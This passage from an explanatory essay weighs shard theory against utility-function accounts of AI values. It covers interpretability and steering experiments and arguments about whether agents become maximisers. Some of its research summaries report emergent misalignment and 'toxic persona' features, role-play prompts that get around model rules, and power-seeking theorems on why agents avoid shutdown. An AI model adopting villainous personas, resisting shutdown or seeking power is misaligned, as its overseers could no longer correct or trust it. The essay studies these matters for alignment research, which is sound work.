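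They also changed the network's plans by editing its activations. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. The network normally took the short path. They added the weights that the probe used to recognise "never" to the activations for squares on the short path, then added the weights for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long path. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they made the same edits with weights from untrained probes.

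| Layer edited | Walking: trained probe | Walking: untrained probe | Pushing: trained probe | Pushing: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These large effects show that the network uses the plans to choose its moves. We could not have learned this just from watching it solve puzzles, since a large collection of habits might have solved them too.

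The plans are weaker evidence about the network's values. The edits made the network take a worse route, but it still put every box on a target, so its goal seems to have stayed the same. It also had only one goal in training, so we can't check whether it would rank outcomes the same way in different contexts. Shard theorists also accept that agents plan. In Pope and Turner's story, the baby's juice value influences which plan she adopts. The Sokoban network does rule out the idea that training by reward can only produce reflexes.

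### A network with several targets

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends the maze study to a game with several targets. The player collects blue, green and red keys, each of which opens a lock, and then takes a gem. The keys are useful only for reaching the gem. When the researcher removed the locks and put each item in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze, the network still went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

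An agent that wanted only the gem would have gone straight to it. Going for the blue key instead is the kind of behaviour shard theorists expect, because it had come first in every successful game with all three locks. A critic can say that the network's utility function gives some value to the keys themselves.

The same channels responded to every target, with different activation levels, rather than each target having its own set of channels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the network go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. Activation normally rises as the player collects each item, so raising it artificially probably makes the network act as if it were later in the game.

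This complicates the contrast between Machine A and Machine B. The network's preferred target depends on the stage of the game, as a shard theorist would expect, but it uses the same channels for every target. A search that assumes each value has its own part of the network could therefore miss some values.

### One scale for many characters

In early 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that adding or subtracting such vectors could quickly change a language model's values without further training. He later lowered this to 35% and then raised it to 65%. Researchers now use the technique widely and call it steering.

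Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to predict utilities from a model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate in larger models, where they did nearly as well as the fitted utilities themselves. This shows that information about the utilities is present in the models, but not that the models use it when they choose.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers offered a model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to do. They fitted utilities to its choices and trained a probe to predict those utilities. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe still worked on topics left out of its training.

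They then steered Gemma with the probe's weights, adding this "preference vector" to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The model's probability of choosing a given task was about 1% when they steered against it and about 99% when they steered toward it. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other was harmless.

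The most important result for shard theory came when the researchers told the model to play different characters. When Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 lower than matching harmless ones. When Gemma played an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 higher. The same vector steered the choices of all six other characters tested. On average, the probability of choosing the favoured task went from about 5% to about 95%.

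The vector would steer every character even if they wanted opposite things, so steering them all doesn't show that they share a single evaluation. Suppose the assistant scores a harmful task at 1 and a harmless one at 5, while the evil character scores them at 4 and 3. If we add 3 to the harmful task and subtract 3 from the harmless one, the assistant prefers the harmful task by 4 to 2. If we do the reverse for the evil character, it prefers the harmless task by 6 to 1. We can control both choices because both characters compare scores on the same scale, even though they score the tasks differently.

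Gemma therefore seems to have a common scale on which a task's score depends partly on the character the model is playing. A utility function defined only over the tasks can't fit this, because it would have to rank the harmful task both above and below the harmless one. To keep a utility function, the critic would have to include the character in the outcome or give each character a separate function. A shard theorist who expected each value to have its own machinery would also be wrong.

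The researchers argue that the vector doesn't simply measure how well the model obeys instructions, such as the instruction to act evil, because steering can make the model choose tasks that go against its instructions. The probe also responded to much smaller changes. When they told the model that it adored cheese, the probe gave tasks involving cheese higher scores, and the size of the increase closely matched the change in the model's choices.

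But the common scale may not exist in every model. Steering had no similar effect on Qwen. The researchers also examined a copy of Qwen that had been trained, not just instructed, to be sadistic. A probe trained on either the usual assistant or the sadistic copy could not predict the other's preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, probes did carry over between characters created by training. The researchers suggest that small models may store all their preferences in one shared representation, while larger ones have enough capacity to keep them separate. If so, larger models may be less like Machine A than smaller ones.

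### Signals that resemble preferences

Other researchers have found signals that are easy to mistake for a utility function. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether a language model tracks how well it is doing. They wrote conversations in which a model must guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". They compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after a paragraph first satisfied the rule, and used the difference as their axis.

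The axis worked in very different settings. On hard maths problems, activations along it were higher when the model was confident of its answer. Steering the model up the axis made it less likely to go back and correct itself, and steering it down had the opposite effect. On programming problems, steering up produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

But when Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option in a list, the model did not pick it more often. They conclude that the axis measures the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. So a signal can affect a model's behaviour in many contexts without being a utility function.

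They also trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word. This training raised the share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest along the axis from 21% to 36.2%. When they asked some of these models to use the preferred word in a program's variable names, the models unexpectedly wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident about the code. A preference learned by choosing from lists had affected a quite different task, which is hard to explain if values are active only in situations like those that formed them.

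Moral judgements can spread in a similar way. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found that some models rated correct sentences as less grammatical if the sentences described something immoral. They also rated an object as worth less if someone had used it to cause harm. Removing the direction that represented moral value from the models' activations made both kinds of rating more accurate. The same representation of moral value was therefore influencing ratings in several contexts, including some where it was irrelevant.

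In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether a signal for good and bad feelings can affect later choices. They built a vector from passages describing states such as contentment and dread. A model then wrote several short passages about its experience in each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser added the vector while the model wrote about one zone, then switched it off and asked the model where it wanted to continue.

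The model's more cheerful writing about one zone might have influenced its choices. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write everything without steering, then added the vector only while it reread its passages about one zone. This changed the stored results of the model's earlier computation but not the visible words. In five of the seven models they tested, it reliably shifted choices towards the zone with the more positive vector, and a stronger vector had a larger effect.

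The preference did not seem to depend on the model's own visit, since the effect was about the same size when the passages described someone else's. The model also expected a third person who had never seen either zone to prefer the same one. So the vector may have led the model to believe that one zone was nicer, which would influence its choice without changing its values.

In the model whose training stages Berg and Kaiser could compare, the effect was nearly absent at first and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This suggests that preference training can create the link between a good or bad signal and a choice.

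Some signals have more limited effects. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a direction associated with incentives in strategic games and found that steering along it changed models' choices only weakly, and only in some cases. This was partly because some models already strongly preferred one action, so steering could do little to increase that preference.

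### Villains from the training text

When developers train a model to do something harmful in one narrow task, it can start to behave badly in unrelated tasks too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a problem for any version of shard theory in which a value learned in one setting should stay there.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to see what changes inside the model. These small networks break a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once, so people can often tell what each feature responds to. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature that the researchers call "toxic persona". Of the features they tested, it was the most effective at making the original model misaligned. In the model's training data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts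 that try to get around a model's rules by having it play a different character. The researchers therefore think the feature represents a character rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for such features in four models with publicly available weights. Harmful training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made it misbehave in up to 62% of cases. Changing single features in a badly behaved model reduced its misbehaviour almost to the original level. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

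A single feature can therefore affect behaviour in many situations, which a critic of shard theory might take as evidence for a single underlying goal. The models already had these features from their original training text, and the harmful training strengthened them. A shard theorist can therefore say that the model had many possible characters, each with its own values, and that training changed which one was active. Kutasov and colleagues' results with Claude fit this account, since Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had another name. But the account is informative only if shard theorists say in advance what activates each character.

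Characters may also consist of smaller parts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* notes that Chen and colleagues found "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and used them to predict and steer models' behaviour. Persona vectors and preference vectors can affect the same model differently. Adding the preference vector made Gemma more evil when it was already playing an evil character, but not when it was playing the usual assistant. The vector seems to have strengthened whatever the current character wanted.

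### What editing a network leaves open

Finding a signal in a network is much easier than finding what causes its choices. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that a probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term thinking in a model with 99.2% accuracy, but steering worked best four to seven layers earlier. Similarly, the probe for Gemma's preference vector generalised best at layer 32, while steering was most effective at layer 23.

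*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how models handle conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases raised the main score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and led to refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four directions, one for each kind of conflict, raised the score to 0.530, though some of the conflicts showed no improvement. A single direction may therefore fail to steer a model because it is the wrong direction, so the failure doesn't prove that no common evaluation exists.

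Successful steering can also be misleading. In the game with keys, many of the edits that redirected the network used activations far larger than any it normally produces. According to the thesis summary, such edits may work through a different mechanism from the one the network uses when it chooses a target by itself. The evidence for one of the thesis's claims is stronger, because setting the activations for some areas to zero, which is within their normal range, reliably kept the network out of those areas.

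Researchers also have trouble knowing when the search is complete. The eleven cheese channels did not account for all the mouse's attraction to cheese, and the researchers who found Gemma's preference vector say that several unrelated directions track its preferences. Removing one of them may therefore change nothing, as with the version of Machine A that keeps two copies of its diamond value.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a change in how much a model values something and a change in what it believes. If we raise the score of one task, the model chooses that task, but it may do so because it now wants that kind of task more, expects the task to go better, or thinks the user would prefer it. We could tell these apart with an edit like the one to Machine A's diamond value, which changes how much the machine wants diamonds wherever they turn up. In a language model, for example,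 we could lower the value of money and then check that the amount the model gives up for other things rises by the same factor whether it is writing an essay, managing someone's email or playing a villain. The model should also still be able to say how much everything costs.

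## Whether context-dependent values merge into one utility function

Editing a trained network can show how it chooses now, but not whether its values would survive if it could notice conflicts between them and change itself. People on both sides generally expect such an agent to remove some of its conflicts, but they disagree about how many and whether it would end up with one utility function.

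### What the agent loses each day

The dog-and-diamond agent has an obvious reason to change. It takes dogs at work and diamonds at home, and ends the day with 1 unit of dog care and 1 diamond. If it swapped both choices, it would have 4 of each. It isn't being money-pumped, since it never ends up with less than it started with, but it is passing up free goods. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats this as a separate failing. He accepts that an agent can be impossible to pump and still have no utility function, and adds the condition that it must not pass up free money.

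We can check that no fixed weights explain what the agent does. Let a unit of dog care be worth *a* and a diamond be worth *b*, with both numbers positive:

- At work it takes 1 unit of dog care over 4 diamonds, so *a* ≥ 4*b*.
- At home it takes 1 diamond over 4 units of dog care, so *b* ≥ 4*a*.

Together these imply *a* ≥ 16*a*, which is impossible if *a* is positive. If the agent swaps, any exchange rate between a quarter of a diamond and 4 diamonds per unit of dog care fits. Four of each is at least as good as 5 units of dog care if *a* ≤ 4*b*, and at least as good as 5 diamonds if *a* ≥ *b*/4.

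This is a case of a general result. The agent can mix its choices over many days. If it chooses only dog care on half the days and only diamonds on the other half, it averages 2.5 of each. If we plot every average it can reach, with dog care on the horizontal axis and diamonds on the vertical axis, the points fill a four-sided shape with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 5). The shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

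A policy is efficient if no other policy gives more of one good without giving less of the other. Efficient policies lie on the upper-right edge of the shape. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape and leaves all of it on one side. The line's slope gives an exchange rate between the two goods, and no other point scores higher at that rate. So every efficient policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the two goods. The agent's present habits put it at (1, 1), far from that edge.

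The result can fail without convexity. Suppose the agent had to choose once and for all between 5 units of dog care a day, 5 diamonds a day, and 2 of each. Two of each is efficient, but it scores 2*a* + 2*b*, and the better of the other options always scores at least 2.5*a* + 2.5*b*. Alternating between the extremes would average 2.5 of each, but that helps only if the agent's values depend on averages rather than on, for example, providing some dog care every day.

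The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem of this kind about groups of people. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies it to a machine that acts for several people with different utility functions. If those people agree about how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, an efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are not enough if the people disagree about those likelihoods.

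Suppose the agent will have a free hour tomorrow. Its dog value assigns a probability of 0.8 to sunshine, while its diamond value assigns 0.8 to rain. Splitting the hour would give each value half an hour. If they instead bet on the weather, with dogs getting the whole hour in sunshine and diamonds getting it in rain, each value's expected share is 0.8 of an hour by its own probabilities, so the bet is better for both. Once the bet is made, the weight on dogs depends on the weather. In general, a value should gain weight when the agent's observations match that value's predictions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) compares this shift to the way Bayes' rule updates beliefs, though the two processes differ. These shifting weights probably matter less inside one agent than between people, because Pope and Turner's shards share a model of the world.

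### Turner's yardstick and Dai's question

Turner used dogs and diamonds to answer a question from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory. Dai asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser, either because its shards agreed on a compromise or because one coalition overpowered the others. Turner accepted that a wide range of such agents would, but he thought this a mild claim because the agent would be making a utility function to help it evaluate its own decisions.

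In Turner's version, the agent daydreams about dogs at work, does its job worse, and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Its shards therefore have a reason to agree on a way of making decisions that keeps them from interfering with each other. They would judge each proposal by what they already want, so they would reject a utility function that led the agent to fill half the universe with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like squiggles, as long as they could foresee that result. Turner also expected the agent to concentrate on situations it was likely to meet, since working out what to do in strange ones takes effort. In a remark quoted in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post sympathetic to shard theory, he added that an agent can use utility as a measure in some situations without having one utility function for all of them.

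Dai asked why the agent would stop there, since an explicit utility function representing both values would keep them from interfering with each other even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with other agents. He also asked why the result would be safe. Shards may not be very clever and could choose a bad utility function, or one that suited them but not us. Competition could also push AI systems to become maximisers before they were ready.

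The example partly supports both Turner and Dai. Suppose the agent comes to value a unit of dog care at 2 diamonds at work and half a diamond at home. It then takes the 4 diamonds at work and the 4 units of dog care at home. This supports Turner, because the agent collects everything it was missing and still has two exchange rates. But suppose work offers 1 unit of dog care or 1.5 diamonds, and home offers 1 unit of dog care or 1 diamond. The agent takes the dog care at work and the diamond at home. Taking the diamonds at work and the dog care at home would have given it the same amount of dog care and half a diamond more. The more varied the offers, the more often two exchange rates leave the agent with less than it could have had, which Dai's argument depends on.

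### Whether a value cares when it is inactive

These calculations count dog care at home toward the dog value, although that value is active only at work. Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions, which doesn't settle whether care at home should count.

If the dog value concerns only dogs at work, and the diamond value only diamonds at home, then swapping would be a mistake. It would cut both dog care at work and diamonds at home from 1 to 0, and the agent wouldn't care about what it got in exchange. Its present day is already the best it can have, so reflection gives it no reason to change. Like the coffee drinker, it has a utility function that mentions places.

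Or perhaps each value, while it is active, cares about its object wherever and whenever it turns up. Suppose that at work the agent gives dog care a weight of 5 and diamonds a weight of 1, and that at home it reverses these weights. It can then judge each possible day in two ways:

| What it chooses | Dog care, diamonds | Score at work | Score at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs at work, diamonds at home | 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |
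| Dogs in both places | 5, 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Diamonds in both places | 0, 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Diamonds at work, dogs at home | 4, 4 | 24 | 24 |

In both places the agent prefers swapping to carrying on as it is, by 24 to 6. But at work it does better by taking the dogs, whatever it later chooses at home. It scores 25 instead of 24 if it will choose dogs at home, and 6 instead of 5 if it will choose diamonds. By the same reasoning, it does better at home by taking the diamonds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who each gain by breaking an agreement that helps them both, except that here both parties are the same agent at different times of day.

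So an agent can see that swapping would be better and still not do it. It needs a way to carry an agreement from one place to the other, such as a promise that it keeps or a change to its own weights. Since it faces the same choices every day, it may also learn that breaking the agreement at work leads it to break the agreement at home.

Turner's argument therefore works only if the agent's values also cover what happens outside the contexts that activate them, and if the agent can bind itself. His example assumes the first condition by treating dogs and diamonds as things the agent wants all day. A defender of shard theory has replied to arguments like his that shards carry different weights in different contexts, so no fixed weights could describe them even after reflection. That is correct if a value concerns only the situations that activate it. If it also concerns other situations, that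 same difference in weights gives the agent a reason to make a deal.

We could tell which kind of value the agent has by asking it at work what it would like at home that evening. The juice value in Pope and Turner's story has at least some influence beyond the immediate context, because it makes the baby turn around for juice she can't see.

### Committees and contracts

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without merging its values. He imagined someone who keeps whichever pizza they already have, pepperoni or mushroom. We can describe this person as a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and either can veto a trade. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences aren't circular. His main real-world example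 was financial markets. Nobody can easily extract a guaranteed profit from a market, but the trades it will make depend on which traders currently hold the wealth, so no single utility function describes it.

He took this back four years later in *Why Not Subagents?*, because Soares had persuaded him that the committee's members would sign contracts. The post's example is a pizza that Wentworth and his co-author David have to share:

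| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. Under the contract, John and David each sometimes give up their veto. They randomly choose which vetoes to give up, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

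Suppose that without the contract they would finish with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The contract might shift 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. They then finish with mushroom 20%, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 50%, and each gains 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and David argue that a committee has a reason to keep making such deals until its preferences fit a single utility function.

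The post lists several gaps in the argument. The members judge each trade by its immediate result, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future trades. The argument also works only if they have similar beliefs about which offers are coming and their bargaining doesn't break down.

Thornley objected in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that members who look ahead don't need the contract. They can refuse to settle for anything worse than what they will be able to get later. If they know that an offer of pepperoni will follow the offer of anchovy, they accept both. If they don't know, they never find out what they missed, so missing it gives them no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will receive. This is a good answer, because most agents are in that position. Thornley accepted that a far-sighted designer might complete a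 short-sighted agent's preferences, but pointed out that this isn't the same as the agent being driven to complete them itself.

Wentworth's committee also differs from a set of shards because its members' preferences are always active. John cares about pizza whether or not anyone is offering him one, and he can use his veto at any time. If, like a shard, he cared only in certain contexts, such as when he could smell mushrooms, he would have no interest in a contract about next week's anchovies. A deal between work and home shards would probably have to be made while the agent was thinking about both, and would favour whichever values were active then.

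### The cost of working out a deal

Pope told Filan that he doubts agents would complete such deals, because they would have to predict every context they will meet. Thirty triggers that can each be present or absent make more than a billion contexts. A critic can answer that the deal itself may be simple, since an agent with one exchange rate has to store only one number instead of a different one for each context.

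But an exchange rate can be hard to choose even when it is easy to store. Suppose the agent agrees to value a unit of dog care and a diamond equally. Both values gain as long as it spends time at both home and work. If it then starts working from home, it gives up a diamond for 4 units of dog care every evening, but never gets the 4 diamonds from work that were meant to make up for this. It would have had more diamonds without the deal. This is what Pope meant by getting the weights wrong.

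The benefit of further deals also shrinks as the agent becomes more consistent. Suppose the agent values a unit of dog care at 1.05 diamonds at work and 0.95 at home. It loses only on offers between those rates. If it refuses to sell a unit of dog care for 1.04 diamonds at work, then refuses to buy one for 0.96 diamonds at home, it has missed a gain of 0.08 diamonds, which is so small that the agent might never bother to close the gap.

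A conflict between values can also be resolved without any deal. Pope and Turner's shoppers avoid the sweets aisle, and Filan mentioned on AXRP that people keep Oreos out of reach because they know they will want to eat them. Pope explained that the values active when a person thinks about their health can lead them to keep the Oreos out of sight, so that the value for eating Oreos never influences the decision. The person becomes more consistent, but only one of the two values is satisfied.

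Filan, who is a vegan, gave a different example from his own life. When he sees meat on a menu, he decides against it because of a general principle, whether or not it looks tasty. Pope thought this was unusual, but suggested that people may learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which leads them to apply the same moral principle to animals as to people. In that case, a wish for consistency is one of the values that shape a person's choices, and it may be stronger in some people than in others.

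### Which values survive reflection

Ngo complained that shard theorists neglect how rational agents emerge from shards. Another reader said the theory begins with simple rules, such as going to a diamond if one is nearby, and ends with shards that negotiate like people, but explains little about how one becomes the other. Turner told Ngo he had written about the question in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* and in his exchange with Dai. He agreed with the other reader that a substantial gap remained, and said he had burned out before he could get past the introductory material.

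In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests that agents come to see their old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. They trade off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which means preserving their existing values and goals. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the aim of maximising welfare. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful.

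An agent that settles on an exchange rate between dogs and diamonds still wants both. An agent that systematises its values might conclude that it liked them because they make a home pleasant, start to value pleasant homes instead, and buy a sofa rather than either one. Ngo says discussions of shards tend to miss this possibility, in which some shards end up with almost no power.

A commenter asked why any agent would merge its values this way. If it values X, Y and Z, and discovers that W explains all three, it still values X, Y and Z. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would check that the shortcut still gave it what it wanted. Ngo replied that the old values often fail to give an answer. Someone with rules against lying and betraying friends may have no procedure for deciding what counts as lying, or what to do when the rules conflict. A broader value supplies that procedure, and a highly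 capable mind would presumably notice and correct parts of its thinking that made no sense.

Ngo's reply gives agents a reason to fill the gaps in their values, but they could do that without making the values simpler. As another participant suggested, a mind can settle a conflict between rules by adding an exception that gives one rule priority in certain situations. As chess experts improve, their rules become finer and gain more exceptions. An agent that reflected in this way would end up with more context-dependent values.

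Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which a broad value narrows. An AI that wants resources in general might come to want only money if money is the only resource in its later training. He notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food, and he expects the first highly general AI systems to systematise less than people do. He calls the whole idea speculative.

Soares has argued that the outcome depends heavily on how an agent resolves conflicts between its values. His example, quoted in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, is that most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, but could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care about people who are out of sight, or might decide that people in front of them matter no more than people in the abstract. Reflection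 could therefore extend a value to every context or weaken it everywhere, and the strength of the feeling doesn't determine which. A person who greatly enjoys mocking their opponents and feels only slightly uneasy about it may still decide in favor of the unease.

Turner replied that a value's strength is some evidence that it will survive, but that the value also has to be active during reflection and in many other contexts. In his diamond story, an AI whose decisions are mainly about diamonds considers changing its values, predicts that the change would lead to fewer diamonds, and rejects it. He also expects an AI to divide resources among its values when they don't directly oppose each other. If one kind of comet is better for making staples and another for making diamonds, an AI that values both can use each kind for what it suits.

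One commenter instead expected the final utility function to come mostly from the few shards most closely tied to reflection. The commenter gets an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, but doesn't think eating it is morally valuable, and on reflection treats the urge as something to plan around. Another commenter pointed out that reflection is a context like any other, so developers could reward an AI when its reflection leads to conclusions that favour diamonds. Shard theorists could at least test this, since their theory predicts that such training will affect which values survive.

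### Whether an agent would choose to become a maximiser

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* doubts that intelligent systems tend towards maximising one fixed utility function over states, and suggests that doing so may be "anti-natural". Its author later based the argument on two premises. The first is that we can make sophisticated intelligent systems only through search processes such as evolution and training, which produce values that change and depend on context. The second is that agents with such values won't choose to replace them with a permanent goal. The author would refuse a pill that turned people into expected utility maximisers, and asks whether readers would take it.

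The post's evidence for the first premise includes fear, play and friendship. These helped the ancestors of mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals now value them for their own sake. This is good evidence that what a search process produces needn't have the process's standard of success as its goal. It is weaker evidence against a single utility function, which could include all three as terms.

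Defenders of the argument can also cite a survey in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked experts to judge how intelligent and how coherent various entities are. The more intelligent ones tended to seem less coherent, with a single ant at one extreme and a human at the other. But the experts may have mistaken simplicity for coherence. An ant does so few things that we can sum them up in one goal, but it might not find new ways to pursue that goal if we put it somewhere unfamiliar.

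The pill example is persuasive partly because we imagine the pill giving someone the wrong utility function. A pill that made someone care about one simple quantity would destroy most of what they value now. But a pill that made the dog-and-diamond agent swap its choices would get it more of both goods, so it would have no reason to refuse unless it cared only about dogs at work and diamonds at home.

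The author would take a pill to weaken a desire that got in the way of things they cared about more. A commenter replied that this would make them more coherent, and asked where a long series of such pills would lead. The author might become a utility maximiser without ever having chosen to, or might stop much earlier, when the remaining conflicts were less trouble than another pill. Another commenter similarly expected agents to resolve the conflicts they care most about without wanting to become maximisers in every situation.

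Even an agent that keeps its own values might build something else that maximises a utility function. When a commenter raised this, the author answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser directly, and that training one would produce context-dependent values again. The commenter replied that we could put any capable mind inside a loop that gets plans from it, scores them, and carries out the highest-scoring one. This would be inefficient at first and a very bad idea for most goals, but determined people could improve it. On the mechanistic reading, the scoring rule would be a utility function because it would determine which plan the system carried out, even if the mind proposing the plans had different values in every context.

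## What the choice of description changes in arguments about AI risk

A system that scores plans and carries out the highest-scoring one is dangerous if its scoring rule is badly wrong, whether the mind proposing the plans has one utility function or a hundred context-dependent values. Both descriptions lead to the same conclusion here, so the choice between them is only a matter of notation. Other arguments about AI risk depend on what the agent's preferences are about. The choice matters if such an argument works under one description and fails under the other, even though some utility function fits the agent's behaviour either way.

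### Counting end states

Many arguments about AI risk concern power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad explains the idea that agents with a wide variety of goals will pursue power because it is useful for achieving them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this, defining power as an agent's average ability to achieve its goal across many goals it might have. A switched-off agent can't do much about any goal, so staying on usually gives it more power.

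Suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We draw a random utility for each of the four end states, independently and from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest utility, so staying on is best 3 times in 4. If staying on let the robot choose among 99 end states, it would be best 99 times in 100.

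Turner and colleagues don't need the random draws. They take any set of utilities and consider every way of shuffling them among the end states. If there are four end states and the utilities are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and the other 18 favour staying on. Any four different numbers give the same split.

This counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, but designers choose rewards deliberately. Someone who wants a robot to shut down on request will try to put the 10 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs also cover only optimal policies, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. They don't show that an agent that seeks power in this sense will take it from people.

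### Recording what the agent does

The figure of 3 in 4 depends on attaching utility to end states. Suppose we instead attach it to histories that include the robot's actions. Suppose also that shutting down disconnects the robot's motors but still lets it issue any of three commands. The commands have no effect, but each one makes a different history. Shutting down and staying on then lead to three possible histories each, so with random utilities, staying on is best only half the time.

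Turner later reached the same conclusion with a different example. An agent watches a screen of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each step. If it starts by flipping the first pixel, the screen freezes and the agent has no further control over it. In a small version, there are four pixels and three steps, and the screen also shows whether the agent still has control. We can compare starting with the first pixel and starting with the second:

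| What utility depends on | Possibilities after losing control | Possibilities after keeping control | How often keeping control is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 7 | 7 in 8 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 16 | 16 in 17 |
| The sequence of screens and actions | 16 | 16 | 1 in 2 |

An agent that keeps control has two more flips, with four choices for each, which makes 16 sequences. Some of these sequences end on the same screen, so there are only seven possible final screens.

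Replacing preferences over world-states with preferences over histories therefore does not necessarily remove the tendency to seek power. Preferences over sequences of screens favour keeping control even more strongly than preferences over the final screen. The tendency disappears only when utility can depend on the actions themselves. If the screen displays every action the agent takes, even a utility function described as being over screens is also one over actions, and the figure falls back to 1 in 2. Turner points out that much the same happens if the agent can see the whole state of the world and that state preserves a record of everything the agent has done.

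Critics of shard theory can use U(h, a) to describe any agent as a utility maximiser. But they have to show that the agent's preferences are about outcomes before they can apply a theorem about end states to conclude that it will seek power.

The figure of 1 in 2 isn't a forecast for real AI either. An agent with random utilities over action histories would usually behave like Shah's twitching robot. Turner has suggested that if we give more weight to simpler utility functions, most of the weight might fall on those that favour power-seeking. Ngo raised the opposite possibility, that neural networks might easily learn rules about how to act but struggle to learn to plan for outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without seeking power. Both suggestions are guesses about what training produces, and we can't use the theorem to tell which is right.

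### Agents that don't maximise anything

The argument that agents tend to seek power doesn't require a utility maximiser, as Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, with three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Suppose a setting from 1 to 6 controls the choice. At 1 the player goes to the ghost, and at any other setting the player goes for fruit. Five of the six settings keep the player alive, even though the choice doesn't depend on utilities.

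The theorem requires the agent to be "retargetable", which means that for each setting that leads to death, we can rearrange the settings so that the agent survives instead. If several rearrangements do this, and they all produce different settings, then several times as many settings lead to survival as to death. An agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

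Context-dependent values can be retargetable too. Suppose one active value determines which of the four end states the robot aims for, and training could equally well have attached that value to any of them. Three of the four possibilities keep the robot on, whether the value scores plans, bids for them or triggers a habit. The argument therefore still applies if the value is called a shard. Turner, who worked on both shard theory and these theorems, now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds the plans produce.

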